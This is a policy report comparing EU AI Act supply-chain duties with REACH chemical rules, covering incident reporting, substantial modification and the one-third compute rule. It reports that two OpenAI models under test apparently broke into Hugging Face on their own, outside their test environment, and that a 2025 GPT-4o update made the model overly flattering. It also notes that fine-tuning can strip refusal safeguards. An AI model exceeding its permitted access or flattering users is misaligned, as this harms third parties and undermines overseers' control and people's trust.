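| 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| 89 | Application builder | AI Office | Suspected breaches of the model provider's duties |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool can count as one. After reporting an incident, the builder must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. Builders of other AI systems have a lighter duty under general product law, which requires them to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe their system presents a risk.

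None of the duties in the table requires the builder to tell the model provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that Article 73 requires builders to cooperate with the authorities but does not require companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. A model provider has to help with an investigation only as far as its written agreement with the builder under Article 25 requires.

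Suppose an employer notices that its hiring tool ranks older applicants lower, and tells the software firm that built it. The firm reports the incident to the national authority, traces the fault to the model, and fixes it by switching to another provider. The firm has done everything the AI Act requires, but the original provider and the other firms that build hiring tools on the same model may never hear of the fault. A rule like REACH's Article 34 would oblige the software firm to tell the provider. The provider would also need a duty to warn its other customers, as a solvent maker does when it sends out a corrected data sheet.

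The right to complain does not fill this gap. Since July 2026, application builders have been able to report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 through a form on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the case. But a model can rank older applicants lower without its provider breaking any of those articles. The builder would have a stronger case if the provider had withheld the required documentation or let it go out of date.

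Employers cannot use the form, because it is only for companies that build a system on a model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An employer that suspects the model itself is at fault must therefore persuade its software supplier to raise the problem.

### Two cases from 2025 and 2026

Users' complaints about the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model too flattering, reached OpenAI quickly. They needed no legal channel, because anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault and many people complained in public at once. Bias in a hiring tool would be much harder to detect this way, since each applicant sees only their own rejection.

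Communication worked less well in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had acted on their own and outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

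Benifei's criticism does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the duty to report serious incidents, which had applied for almost a year, may not cover a break-in by models under test. The case also fits poorly into any scheme based on a supply chain. Hugging Face was an outsider in this break-in, more like a factory's neighbour than its customer, and neither Article 34 of REACH nor the AI Act's complaint form is designed for outsiders.

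### Hosted models and released weights

A solvent maker cannot see how a drum of solvent is used after selling it. A company that runs its model as an online service receives every request and produces every answer, so it can look for signs of misuse, correct the model for all customers at once, and cut off individual customers. A company that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do none of this for the copies other people run.

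In a case between these two, a cloud company runs a model that another company developed. Schnurr notes that the application builder may then have a contract only with the cloud company.

| | Provider's own service | Another company's cloud | Released weights | Drum of solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer or maker see the use? | Yes, unless the contract limits this | Depends on its contract with the cloud company | No | No |
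| Can it correct a fault? | Yes, for everyone | With the cloud company's help | Only in a new version, which users may ignore | Only in new deliveries |
| Can it stop a customer? | Yes | With the cloud company's help | No | Only by refusing further deliveries |

Released weights are even harder to control than solvents. A body shop eventually runs out of solvent if deliveries stop, but weights do not get used up, and anyone who has them can copy them.

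Even a provider that hosts its model sees only part of what happens. In the hiring example, it might see a CV and the score its model gave, but not who got the job or whether the rejected applicant would have done it well. Schnurr writes that builders, such as the software firm, must keep the logs under their control but typically have no access to logs from a model they reach over the internet. The two companies may have to combine their records to find out why a tool rejected somebody.

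REACH relies on customers to report problems because the manufacturer cannot observe how they use its chemicals. An AI provider that hosts its model can observe how it is used, so a law could reasonably require the provider to monitor for faults, investigate reports and warn other builders. The law would have to set a minimum level of monitoring, because providers required to act only on known faults would benefit from not looking for them.

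When a developer releases a model's weights, most of its duties have to apply before release, while it can still decide not to publish. After release, only the companies that run the model can monitor it. Yet the AI Act's documentation exemption for open-source models favours the developers least able to correct a mistake later. A reasonable defence of the exemption is that a builder with the weights and enough skilled staff can test the model as much as it likes and keep using the same version.

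### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring hiring tools means reading people's CVs. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) explains that companies selling hosted AI commonly ask customers for permission to use their data to improve the product. A provider that uses data this way may become legally responsible for the personal data and need its own legal basis for using them. For sensitive data, such as health information, Brown thinks the only legal basis is probably explicit consent. That would be hard to get from job applicants, who deal with the employer and may never have heard of the model provider.

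Brown's argument is about improving products, and a provider might have a different legal basis for safety checks. Either way, a useful fault report does not need to contain real CVs. A software firm that suspects age bias can write pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, then send the provider the CVs and their scores. The provider can repeat the test without seeing anyone's personal data.

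Trade secrets are harder to protect. A software firm's instructions to the model may be the most valuable part of its product, and the model provider may sell a competing tool. Chemical companies have the same worry. Participants in the TNO workshops said that direct contact was no solution where a customer and a registrant competed. A use map helps because it describes a whole sector without revealing what any one company does, but an incident report has to describe a particular product.

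Schnurr suggests that model suppliers could give their most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to the builder. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that Apple, Microsoft and others supported, and the suggestion would suit large suppliers. But a third party could also check a builder's evidence and tell the supplier only what it needs to find the fault.

A small firm may also fear losing access to the model if it complains. The Commission promises to keep complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones through the builders' channel, and a provider might guess who had complained about an unusual fault. Schnurr also proposes a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with standard reports and safeguards for trade secrets. If the database left out reporting companies' names, a software firm could warn others about a model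 without risking its own contract.

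## When a customer's changes make it a supplier

Under both REACH and the AI Act, a customer becomes a supplier when it changes a product so much that no company further up the chain has assessed the result. A body shop that only reports a faulty glove is still a customer. The two laws use very different tests to decide when a change is large enough.

### Mixtures and new substances

Under REACH, a customer becomes a manufacturer when its process turns its ingredients into a different substance. It must then register that substance if it makes a tonne or more a year. A substance is a chemical element or compound, including any impurities left over from making it. A customer that only combines substances has made a mixture and remains a downstream user, however many ingredients it uses.

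Suppose the paint maker buys butyl acetate, a common lacquer solvent, and mixes it with resin and pigment. All three are still present in the tin, so the paint maker is a downstream user. If it starts making the solvent itself, by reacting butanol with acetic acid, it becomes a manufacturer, even if it puts every litre into its own lacquer. It will then normally have to join the companies that have already registered butyl acetate and pay a share of the cost of their data.

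This line is fairly clear because a laboratory can check it. Butanol and butyl acetate have different formulas and boiling points, so a chemist with ordinary instruments can tell them apart. The firm's intentions and the name on the label make no difference. Under ECHA's guidance on naming substances, a substance normally takes the name of its main constituent if that constituent makes up at least 80 per cent of it. Plant extracts and refinery products are harder to classify because their composition varies between batches. Unclear identity was one of the main faults in the dossiers that ECHA checked.

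Lawmakers made exceptions where applying the chemical definition strictly would give absurd results. Many car lacquers harden when the painter adds a second component that reacts with the resin, so the body shop technically makes a new substance each time it uses one. Annex V of REACH exempts substances that form this way during end use, as long as nobody sells them separately.

A new substance is not necessarily more dangerous than the old ones, and changing the proportions of a mixture can add danger without creating a new substance. If the paint maker raises the share of solvent in its lacquer from 50 to 70 per cent, it remains a downstream user, but painters will breathe in more vapour. The new lacquer is outside the supplier's exposure scenario, so the paint maker must treat it like any other uncovered use unless an exemption applies. It may therefore have to show that the change is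 safe even though it has not become a manufacturer.

### Substantial changes to a high-risk system

The AI Act has one test for changes to AI systems and another for changes to models. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider if it remains high-risk. A customer can also become a provider by changing only a system's purpose, as when an employer sets up the office chatbot to rank applicants.

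*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, however, the modifier does not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

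Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a hiring tool. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the retailer or the vendor then changes it in one of these ways:

| Change | Who makes it | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Also rate existing staff for promotion, using attendance data and performance reviews, and analyse candidates' videos | Retailer | Probably, if the assessment did not anticipate it |
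| Use the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear: it affects more people, but the tool works as before |
| Retrain it regularly on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Unclear: results may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Retailer | Unclear: the risk may change although the code does not |
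| Replace the underlying model with a newer version | Vendor | Depends largely on what the assessment foresaw |

In the last case the vendor is already the provider, so nobody's role changes, but the vendor may need a new assessment.

The chemical test does not depend on what the supplier foresaw, so butyl acetate is a different substance from butanol whatever the butanol supplier wrote in its dossier. Under the AI Act, however, the same retraining could be routine for one hiring tool and substantial for another, because only one vendor planned for it. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A vendor that defines its assessment broadly does more work at the start, but its customers can then change more without becoming providers. A vendor with a narrow assessment leaves that work to its customers, who may not notice that they have taken it on.

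Planning ahead could also help application builders whose model provider keeps replacing the model. A hiring-software firm could state in its first assessment that it will move to newer versions, name the tests each version must pass, and set the largest acceptable score gap between equally qualified older and younger applicants. A version within those limits would arguably be a planned change. Article 43(4) already works this way for systems that keep learning after sale, if the assessment and the technical documentation set out the changes in advance. Schnurr leaves open whether replacing the whole model could qualify.

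Schnurr finds that the modifier has no direct duty to tell the original vendor about a substantial modification, so the vendor may never find out.

### Proposals for a clearer test

The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and was still preparing them in June 2026. Schnurr's paper, written for CERRE, suggests that they should contain:

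- criteria, such as new functions that add risk, or a significant change in accuracy, bias or robustness;
- a list of the places where changes occur, namely the model, the software around it, the safeguards, and the human arrangements for oversight and accountability;
- examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that do not, as in the EU's guidance on software in medical devices.

The list of places would be especially useful to deployers. Having recruiters read fewer rejected applications can change the risk as much as a programmer's changes to the software, but an employer may not think of it as a modification.

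Schnurr wants to exempt routine updates from the rule, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. The exemption would suit firms that update their products constantly, including Microsoft, which supported the series of papers. The point about safety is still fair, because a vendor that finds age bias in its tool should not have a reason to delay fixing it.

This approach risks gradual drift. A retailer could retrain its tool every month, changing it only slightly each time, and after two years be using a tool very unlike the one the vendor assessed. Schnurr therefore suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns that this would create more compliance work. That work might be modest if the retailer ran a fixed set of invented CVs through the tool once a year and compared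 the ranking with the original one.

### The one-third rule for models

A firm can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it. Under the AI Act, this may produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a firm that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant difference is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

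A common estimate of training compute is:

*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is a third of that, 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The hiring-software firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each. Another company trains it further on 6 trillion tokens of text in European languages.

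| Modification | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the original | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on CVs | 50 million | 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.0003% | No |
| Further training on European languages | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 40% | Yes |

The hiring-software firm is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000 and would need five billion CVs to reach it.

The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so for ordinary training the rule in effect tests whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

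Few modifications today meet the criterion for making the modifier a provider. The European Commission acknowledges this in the guidelines and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", since it expects firms to use more compute on modifications in future. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

A customer that fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service may not count as having modified it. The customer uploads its data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. According to the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

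### What the new provider has to do

A firm whose changes make it a supplier has to document only those changes. It must describe the modification and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. The company that trained on European languages would not have to document the first 15 trillion tokens, which it may know little about. REACH is stricter, because a paint maker that starts to produce butyl acetate must register the whole substance. But the paint maker can use test data that other registrants already hold, while a firm that modifies a model has no comparable right to the original developer's files.

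The relief does not extend to systemic risk. If the original model was classified as posing such a risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The Commission's FAQ and the CMS guide both describe a modifier's duties as limited to the modification and omit this exception, which matters most to the few firms that could afford modifications this large.

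A company that keeps its modified model in-house may avoid the model-level duties. Schnurr explains that the preamble to the AI Act exempts a company's own model used purely for internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and that the model does not pose a systemic risk. An employer that used its model to rank applicants would probably not qualify, because the ranking would affect the applicants' rights. REACH has no such general exemption for internal use, so the paint maker must register a solvent it never sells on its own.

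### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not disclose their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Threshold | Fallback line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | About 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

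The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model further on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is 2 per cent of the original compute, far below the main rule's threshold. But if the company does not know the original figure, the same training is almost four times the fallback threshold, and the company would count as a provider. The hiring-software firm would not count as one in either case, since even the fallback threshold is about 1,600 times the compute it used for fine-tuning.

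This problem will arise mainly with models that anyone can download. The modifier can count the parameters in the weights, but it cannot tell from them how much text the developer used for training. The developer could remove the uncertainty by publishing that one figure.

The fallback also changes whenever the thresholds do. The Commission's draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The fallback, a third of that figure, would have been ten times lower than it is now. The Commission planned to review the compute thresholds in 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

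The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The Commission's FAQ still stated it in April, and the changes to the AI Act that Mayer Brown described in July mainly concern high-risk systems, deadlines and prohibited uses, and do not alter it. The AI Office has since published a separate list of answers that covers models modified by another company. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that responsibility may depend on the extent of the modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system. None of this guidance binds the courts. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

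### Small changes that weaken safeguards

Compute is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help acquiring chemical weapons. Williams and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which further training weakened or removed these safeguards. This can happen cheaply and even by accident, when a firm fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose and does not realise that the model has become more likely to help with harmful requests.

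Modifiers can also make a model more capable without much training. Williams and colleagues count "scaffolding" as a modification. This is software around the model that lets it, for example, use other programs or carry out a task in several steps. Scaffolding can use no training compute, in which case it counts as zero under the one-third rule.

These experiments show that small changes can matter, but they don't measure how often fine-tuning by companies causes harm in practice. The danger also depends on the model. Removing the refusals from a model that couldn't give useful help with weapons anyway does little damage. Williams and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for highly capable models and those with published weights.

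The rule can be wrong in either direction. The company that added 6 trillion tokens of European text becomes a provider, although its model may just write better Finnish and be no more dangerous than before. The firm that fine-tuned on CVs may have weakened the safeguards of a powerful model, but it has no duty to test the model again. It must assess its hiring tool as a high-risk system, but that assessment is about hiring. Testing whether the tool ranks older applicants fairly will not show whether it now answers questions about weapons.

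The Commission could argue that a modification using little compute still makes a company a provider, because the criterion in its guidelines is a significant change in the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute figure is "indicative". But in its FAQ, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" their modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A firm that relied on that sentence would have good reason to complain if the Commission later treated it as a provider below that threshold.

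With a simple compute threshold, a firm can work out its position before it starts training, without paying for an evaluation, and thousands of small developers do not have to wonder whether they have become model providers. But the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. REACH also uses a simple test for who becomes a manufacturer, but this is less risky because a paint maker that does not count as a manufacturer must still deal with any use outside its supplier's exposure scenario. The AI Act has no equivalent second check for a firm that modifies a model and stays below the threshold.

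### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues are concerned that modifications could undermine the rules for original developers. They compare three responses, focusing on the EU and the United Kingdom.

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change and gives a regulator someone to act against when the original developer's precautions fail. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. A rule for all of them would be hard to enforce and would burden the smallest most. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit it to modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

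Another option is to put more duties on the original developers, who are fewer and generally have more money and staff. The law could require them to build in certain safeguards and restrict some kinds of modification. But no developer can anticipate every change, and the regulator might have no direct way to intervene when the developer's measures fail. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding harmless modifications. The hiring-software firm could be barred from fine-tuning on CVs because its supplier was worried about a different customer.

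The lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance for modifiers, or clarify how existing law on compensation for harm applies to them, without passing new rules. This keeps regulation narrow but may not be enough, and guidance will have little effect on someone who removes safeguards on purpose.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and that any regulation of original developers include duties to reduce the risks from modification. They also recommend that governments monitor what modifiers do and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Waiting to impose duties on modifiers makes sense for hosted models, because a provider that runs the fine-tuning can test the result before the customer uses it. It is less convincing for published weights, which will be impossible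 to recall by the time a government has observed a dangerous pattern of modification.

The EU's position is close to this recommendation, though part of it is only implied. The one-third rule regulates modifiers directly but applies to hardly any of them. The Commission justifies the rule by saying that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such large modifications. This suggests that providers of systemic-risk models should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a developer that plans to publish its model's weights would need to test before release how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

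Lawmakers could also add a lighter duty modelled on the customer's check under REACH. A firm that fine-tuned a highly capable model would rerun a short set of the original developer's safety tests and compare the results with the published ones. If the new results were no worse, the firm would keep a record and continue. If they were worse, it would have to repair the safeguards, ask the developer for help or choose another model. The hiring-software firm could probably complete the check in a day if the developer supplied automated tests. Like the REACH check, the duty would catch only accidents, because someone who wanted a model without safeguards would not run the tests.

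## Chains with many links: mixtures, finished goods and AI agents

A tin of car lacquer may contain twenty ingredients from a dozen suppliers. Each supplier has assessed only its own ingredients, not the lacquer, and the body shop that sprays it deals only with the paint maker. Safety information therefore reaches the body shop through several companies, each of which decides what to pass on and in what form. AI products are starting to be put together in a similar way, as companies build agents out of several models and outside services.

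### One data sheet for twenty ingredients

The paint maker can choose how to pass on the relevant parts of its ingredients' exposure scenarios. It can attach the originals, work their conditions into the 16 sections of the lacquer's own data sheet, or add a short summary. Attaching the originals takes the least work, but it could leave a painter with twenty documents that recommend different gloves.

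To write a single set of instructions, the paint maker must choose between the ingredients' conditions. One method that the chemical industry has developed starts by looking for the "lead component", the ingredient that poses the greatest risk by a given route, such as breathing. The paint maker then applies that ingredient's safety measures to the whole mixture, on the reasoning that they will be strict enough for everything else in the tin. Here is a simplified version with invented figures, for a lacquer sprayed in a ventilated booth:

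| Ingredient | Share of the lacquer | Breathed in (mg/m³) | No-effect level (mg/m³) | Risk ratio for air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main solvent | 50% | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Second solvent | 10% | 2.4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Additive | 1% | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The second solvent is the lead component, although the lacquer contains five times as much of the main solvent. All three ratios are below 1, so the booth appears safe.

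But if all three ingredients damage the liver in the same way, toxicologists would normally add the ratios, which gives 1.8. Each registrant could truthfully report that its own substance was safe in the booth, and the painter could still be at risk. Only the paint maker can discover this, because none of the registrants knows the recipe.

Another method starts from the task. The cleaning products industry led the development of Safe Use Information for Mixtures, short sheets meant to be easier to follow than exposure scenarios. A trade association describes a typical task and the precautions it needs, and the manufacturer checks that its ingredients are safe under those conditions. The reader gets one sheet for the task, but usually without the figures behind the advice, so a shop whose conditions differ slightly cannot redo the calculation. Otten and colleagues found that end users' representatives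 had apparently played little part in developing tools of this kind.

Both methods depend on someone having registered the ingredients. In a targeted check of imports, one in three substances in mixtures had no REACH registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). An importer of a mixture with unregistered substances may have no scenario to start from.

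### What suppliers of finished goods must disclose

REACH defines an object as an "article" if its shape, surface or design determines its function more than its chemical composition does. Paint is a mixture, and a bicycle is an article. Suppliers of articles do not have to provide a safety data sheet. Article 33 requires much less of them, and only if their product contains more than 0.1 per cent by weight of a substance of very high concern.

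The supplier must then give its business customers enough information to use the article safely, including at least the name of the substance. It must give the same information free to any consumer who asks, within 45 days, whether or not they have bought anything. Under Article 7(2), an EU producer or an importer must also notify ECHA if its articles contain more than a tonne of the substance a year in total. It does not have to notify ECHA if it can rule out exposure, or if somebody has already registered the substance for that use.

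The duty in Article 33 covers only information "available to the supplier". A shop that knows only the name of a substance can therefore comply by giving the name. The painter learned from the solvent's exposure scenario how long to work, what ventilation to use and which gloves to wear, but a cyclist may learn only that the handlebar grips contain a certain plasticiser.

### A bicycle or its handlebar grips

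For several years, EU countries disagreed about what to weigh. Kokott (2015), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015*, an adviser's opinion to the EU's Court of Justice, describes the example that several governments used, a bicycle whose plastic handlebars contain listed plasticisers. Suppose each grip weighs 60 grams and contains 6 grams of plasticiser:

| What is weighed | Total weight | Plasticiser | Concentration | Above 0.1%? |
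|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grip | 60 g | 6 g | 10% | Yes |
| Racing bicycle with two grips | 10 kg | 12 g | 0.12% | Yes |
| City bicycle with the same two grips | 15 kg | 12 g | 0.08% | No |

If the limit applied to the whole bicycle, the seller of the racing bicycle would have to disclose the plasticiser and the seller of the city bicycle would not, although the grips are identical. A manufacturer could also avoid the duty by fitting a heavier frame.

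The European Commission and ECHA nevertheless took this view in their 2011 guidance. Five member states and Norway disagreed. France announced that it would apply the limit to each component, and two French trade federations, one for retailers and one for DIY stores, challenged the announcement in court.

The Commission argued that a company that sells a bicycle supplies the bicycle, not its components. Kokott replied that handlebars keep their shape and function when fitted to a bicycle, and that REACH expressly ends an object's status as an article only when it becomes waste. The judges agreed that the limit applies to each component that is itself an article (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified*, 2015, press release on case C-106/14).

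The ruling also settled who has to do what. A bicycle maker notifies ECHA only about articles it makes or assembles itself, and an EU company that makes grips notifies ECHA about those. An importer of complete bicycles counts as the importer of every component. The Court accepted that importers may struggle to get information from suppliers outside the EU, but held that this does not release them from the duty. Every supplier of the bicycle, including the shop, must be able to name the plasticiser in the grips.

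Industry representatives argued that checking every component would raise the cost of examining a shoe from €2,400 to €22,800. In *EU Court overrules regulators, protects people from toxic chemicals*, ClientEarth lawyer Crean calls this plainly untrue, because a company must know what is in the components before it can assess the whole shoe. Crean's argument holds for a company that works from its suppliers' data. A company without such data could grind up the shoe and test it once if the rule applied to the whole shoe, but would have to test the sole, lining and laces separately if it applied to each component. Most of the extra €20,400 is therefore due to missing information. If each component maker had named the listed substances it used, the shoe company would have had little to test.

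### What inspectors found in finished goods

Between October 2017 and December 2018, inspectors in 15 countries checked how well companies were passing on the information. ECHA's *Substances in Articles Pilot project report* (2019) covers 405 companies and 682 articles, mainly clothing, electronics, home furnishings, and plastic and rubber goods. The inspectors found a listed substance above 0.1 per cent in 84 articles, or 12 per cent. Most of these contained phthalates, a family of plasticisers, but they also found a foaming agent in yoga mats and in the lining of a hockey helmet.

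Suppliers failed to give business customers the required information for 89 per cent of the articles covered by the duty to inform. In 32 of 37 cases, the inspected company had received no information from its own supplier. The report concludes that information sometimes disappears along supply chains with several levels, or never existed.

These percentages are based on a few dozen articles, and inspectors chose products and materials that were likely to contain listed substances. The percentages therefore do not measure how often suppliers across the market fail to meet the duty. But this selection does not explain why so few suppliers disclosed the listed substances that were in their products.

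Consumers rarely used their right to ask. Inspectors judged that suppliers had failed in their duty to consumers for 31 of 55 articles, but consumers had asked about only five. Suppliers missed the 45-day deadline for four of those. In most of the other cases, inspectors probably recorded a failure because the company could not have answered if someone had asked.

Voluntary audits of some companies help explain the silence. Of 202 companies, 117 relied on what their suppliers told them and 39 ran their own chemical tests. Only 36 had ever received information from a supplier about a listed substance in an article. A company that hears nothing may conclude that its goods contain no listed substances, even though its supplier may not have checked. Only 31 had ever downgraded or dropped a supplier for providing poor information.

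Laboratory tests found problems that did not show up in the paperwork. Inspectors or companies had tested 81 of the 84 articles chemically, and the authorities had arranged 78 of those tests. Inspectors had less success tracing the problems back up the supply chain. In 32 cases, a company's supplier had told it nothing, and inspectors referred only six of these cases to the authority responsible for that supplier. Many suppliers were outside the EU.

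### The SCIP database

The EU also tried to use a public database to get the information to people when suppliers fail to pass it on. Since January 2021, companies that supply articles containing listed substances above 0.1 per cent have had to notify SCIP, a database that ECHA runs under the EU's waste law. They report which substance is present, where it is in the product, and its approximate concentration. The database was mainly meant to help recyclers, who may receive a bicycle twenty years after it was last sold.

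In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to abolish SCIP. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) argues that few people use the database, that its contents may be too complex for recyclers and consumers, and that it duplicates Article 33. As of March 2022, about 7,600 companies had filed 24 million notifications, while some 500,000 might eventually have to file. The Commission expects digital product passports, electronic records attached to individual products, to provide some of the same information from 2027. It also plans a common EU platform for chemicals data by 2030.

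The Commission estimates the saving for companies at €225 million a year. It assumes that 10,000 companies each notify 1,500 articles, and that each notification takes half an hour at €30 an hour. The estimate depends heavily on the half-hour assumption, and a company that files tens of thousands of notifications by software probably spends far less time on each one. The Commission thinks the total could also be higher, because the number of notifications is uncertain.

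The argument that SCIP duplicates Article 33 is weaker than it looks, because SCIP makes similar data available to recyclers, whom Article 33 leaves out. Article 33 requires a supplier to inform the next buyer, and a recycler is not a buyer in that chain. By the time the bicycle reaches the recycler it is waste, which REACH does not treat as an article, so nobody has to name the plasticiser.

FEAD, which represents Europe's waste management industry, warned that ending the SCIP database without a working alternative could undermine some recycling. The European Committee of the Regions (2026), an advisory body of local and regional politicians, wants to keep it until product passports offer at least the same traceability across the EU.

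The proposal is part of a wider package of environmental changes, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden*. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on four of the package's six files in June 2026, according to ERP's *Environmental Omnibus Council adopts position and ENVI drafts EPR simplification reports* (2026). In mid-October, Parliament and the governments were still negotiating over the file that contains the repeal, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* (2026). The duty to notify remains in force unless they adopt the change.

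### An AI agent with parts from many companies

Schnurr uses a financial adviser as an example of an AI agent with many parts. Separate components analyse data, plan trades, carry them out and evaluate the risk, and each may run on a different model. The agent may also call on outside services, such as a search engine.

Suppose the hiring-software firm replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads applications, looks up previous employers on the web, ranks the candidates and invites some to an interview. It buys the agent from a company that has assembled it from other companies' products:

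| Supplier | What it supplies | Contract with the hiring-software firm? | Aware of the hiring use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent company | The assembled agent | Yes | Yes |
| Developer A | Model that ranks candidates | No, only with the agent company | Perhaps |
| Developer B | Model that summarises CVs | No, only with the cloud company | Probably not |
| Cloud company | Computers, and access to B's model | No, only with the agent company | Probably not |
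| Search service | Web pages about employers | No | No |

As with the lacquer, parts that are acceptable separately may cause harm together. Schnurr notes that interaction between an agent's components can produce new behaviour, so somebody has to analyse the whole system. For example, B's model might shorten CVs by leaving out the reasons for career breaks, which would be harmless in most uses. A's model might then treat an unexplained break as a sign of unreliability. Together they would mark down parents who had stayed at home with young children, and neither developer would see this in its own tests. The hiring-software firm cannot add up risk ratios for its components, as the paint maker can for its ingredients, so it must test the assembled agent.

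The problem of the bicycle and its grips also has an AI version. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 applications, 50 of them in Polish, and misreads half of those 50. That adds only 0.25 percentage points to its overall error rate, but it harms half of the Polish-speaking applicants. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring the builder of a high-risk system to document its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on, as well as overall. However, these figures are broken down by group of people, not by component, so they may reveal a problem without showing which model caused it.

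Schnurr takes the idea of an "accountability horizon", the limit of what a company can see of its chain, from Cobbe, Veale and Singh's *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). Here the horizon limits what companies can see both up and down the chain. The hiring-software firm may never have heard of developer B, and B may not know that anybody uses its model for hiring. The search service connects to the agent only while the agent is running, so it may never be told what the search is for.

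### Written agreements with suppliers

An early draft of the AI Act took little account of chains like this. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticised it for assuming that one provider supplies its users directly. They described seven common arrangements, including one in which a contractor builds a system to order and the client becomes legally responsible for software it may not fully understand. They wanted the law to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models they could access only through an online connection, because those companies would be selling something they could not fully observe.

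The final Act allows such systems and relies on contracts to get builders the missing information. Under Article 25(4), the builder of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply with the Act, in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

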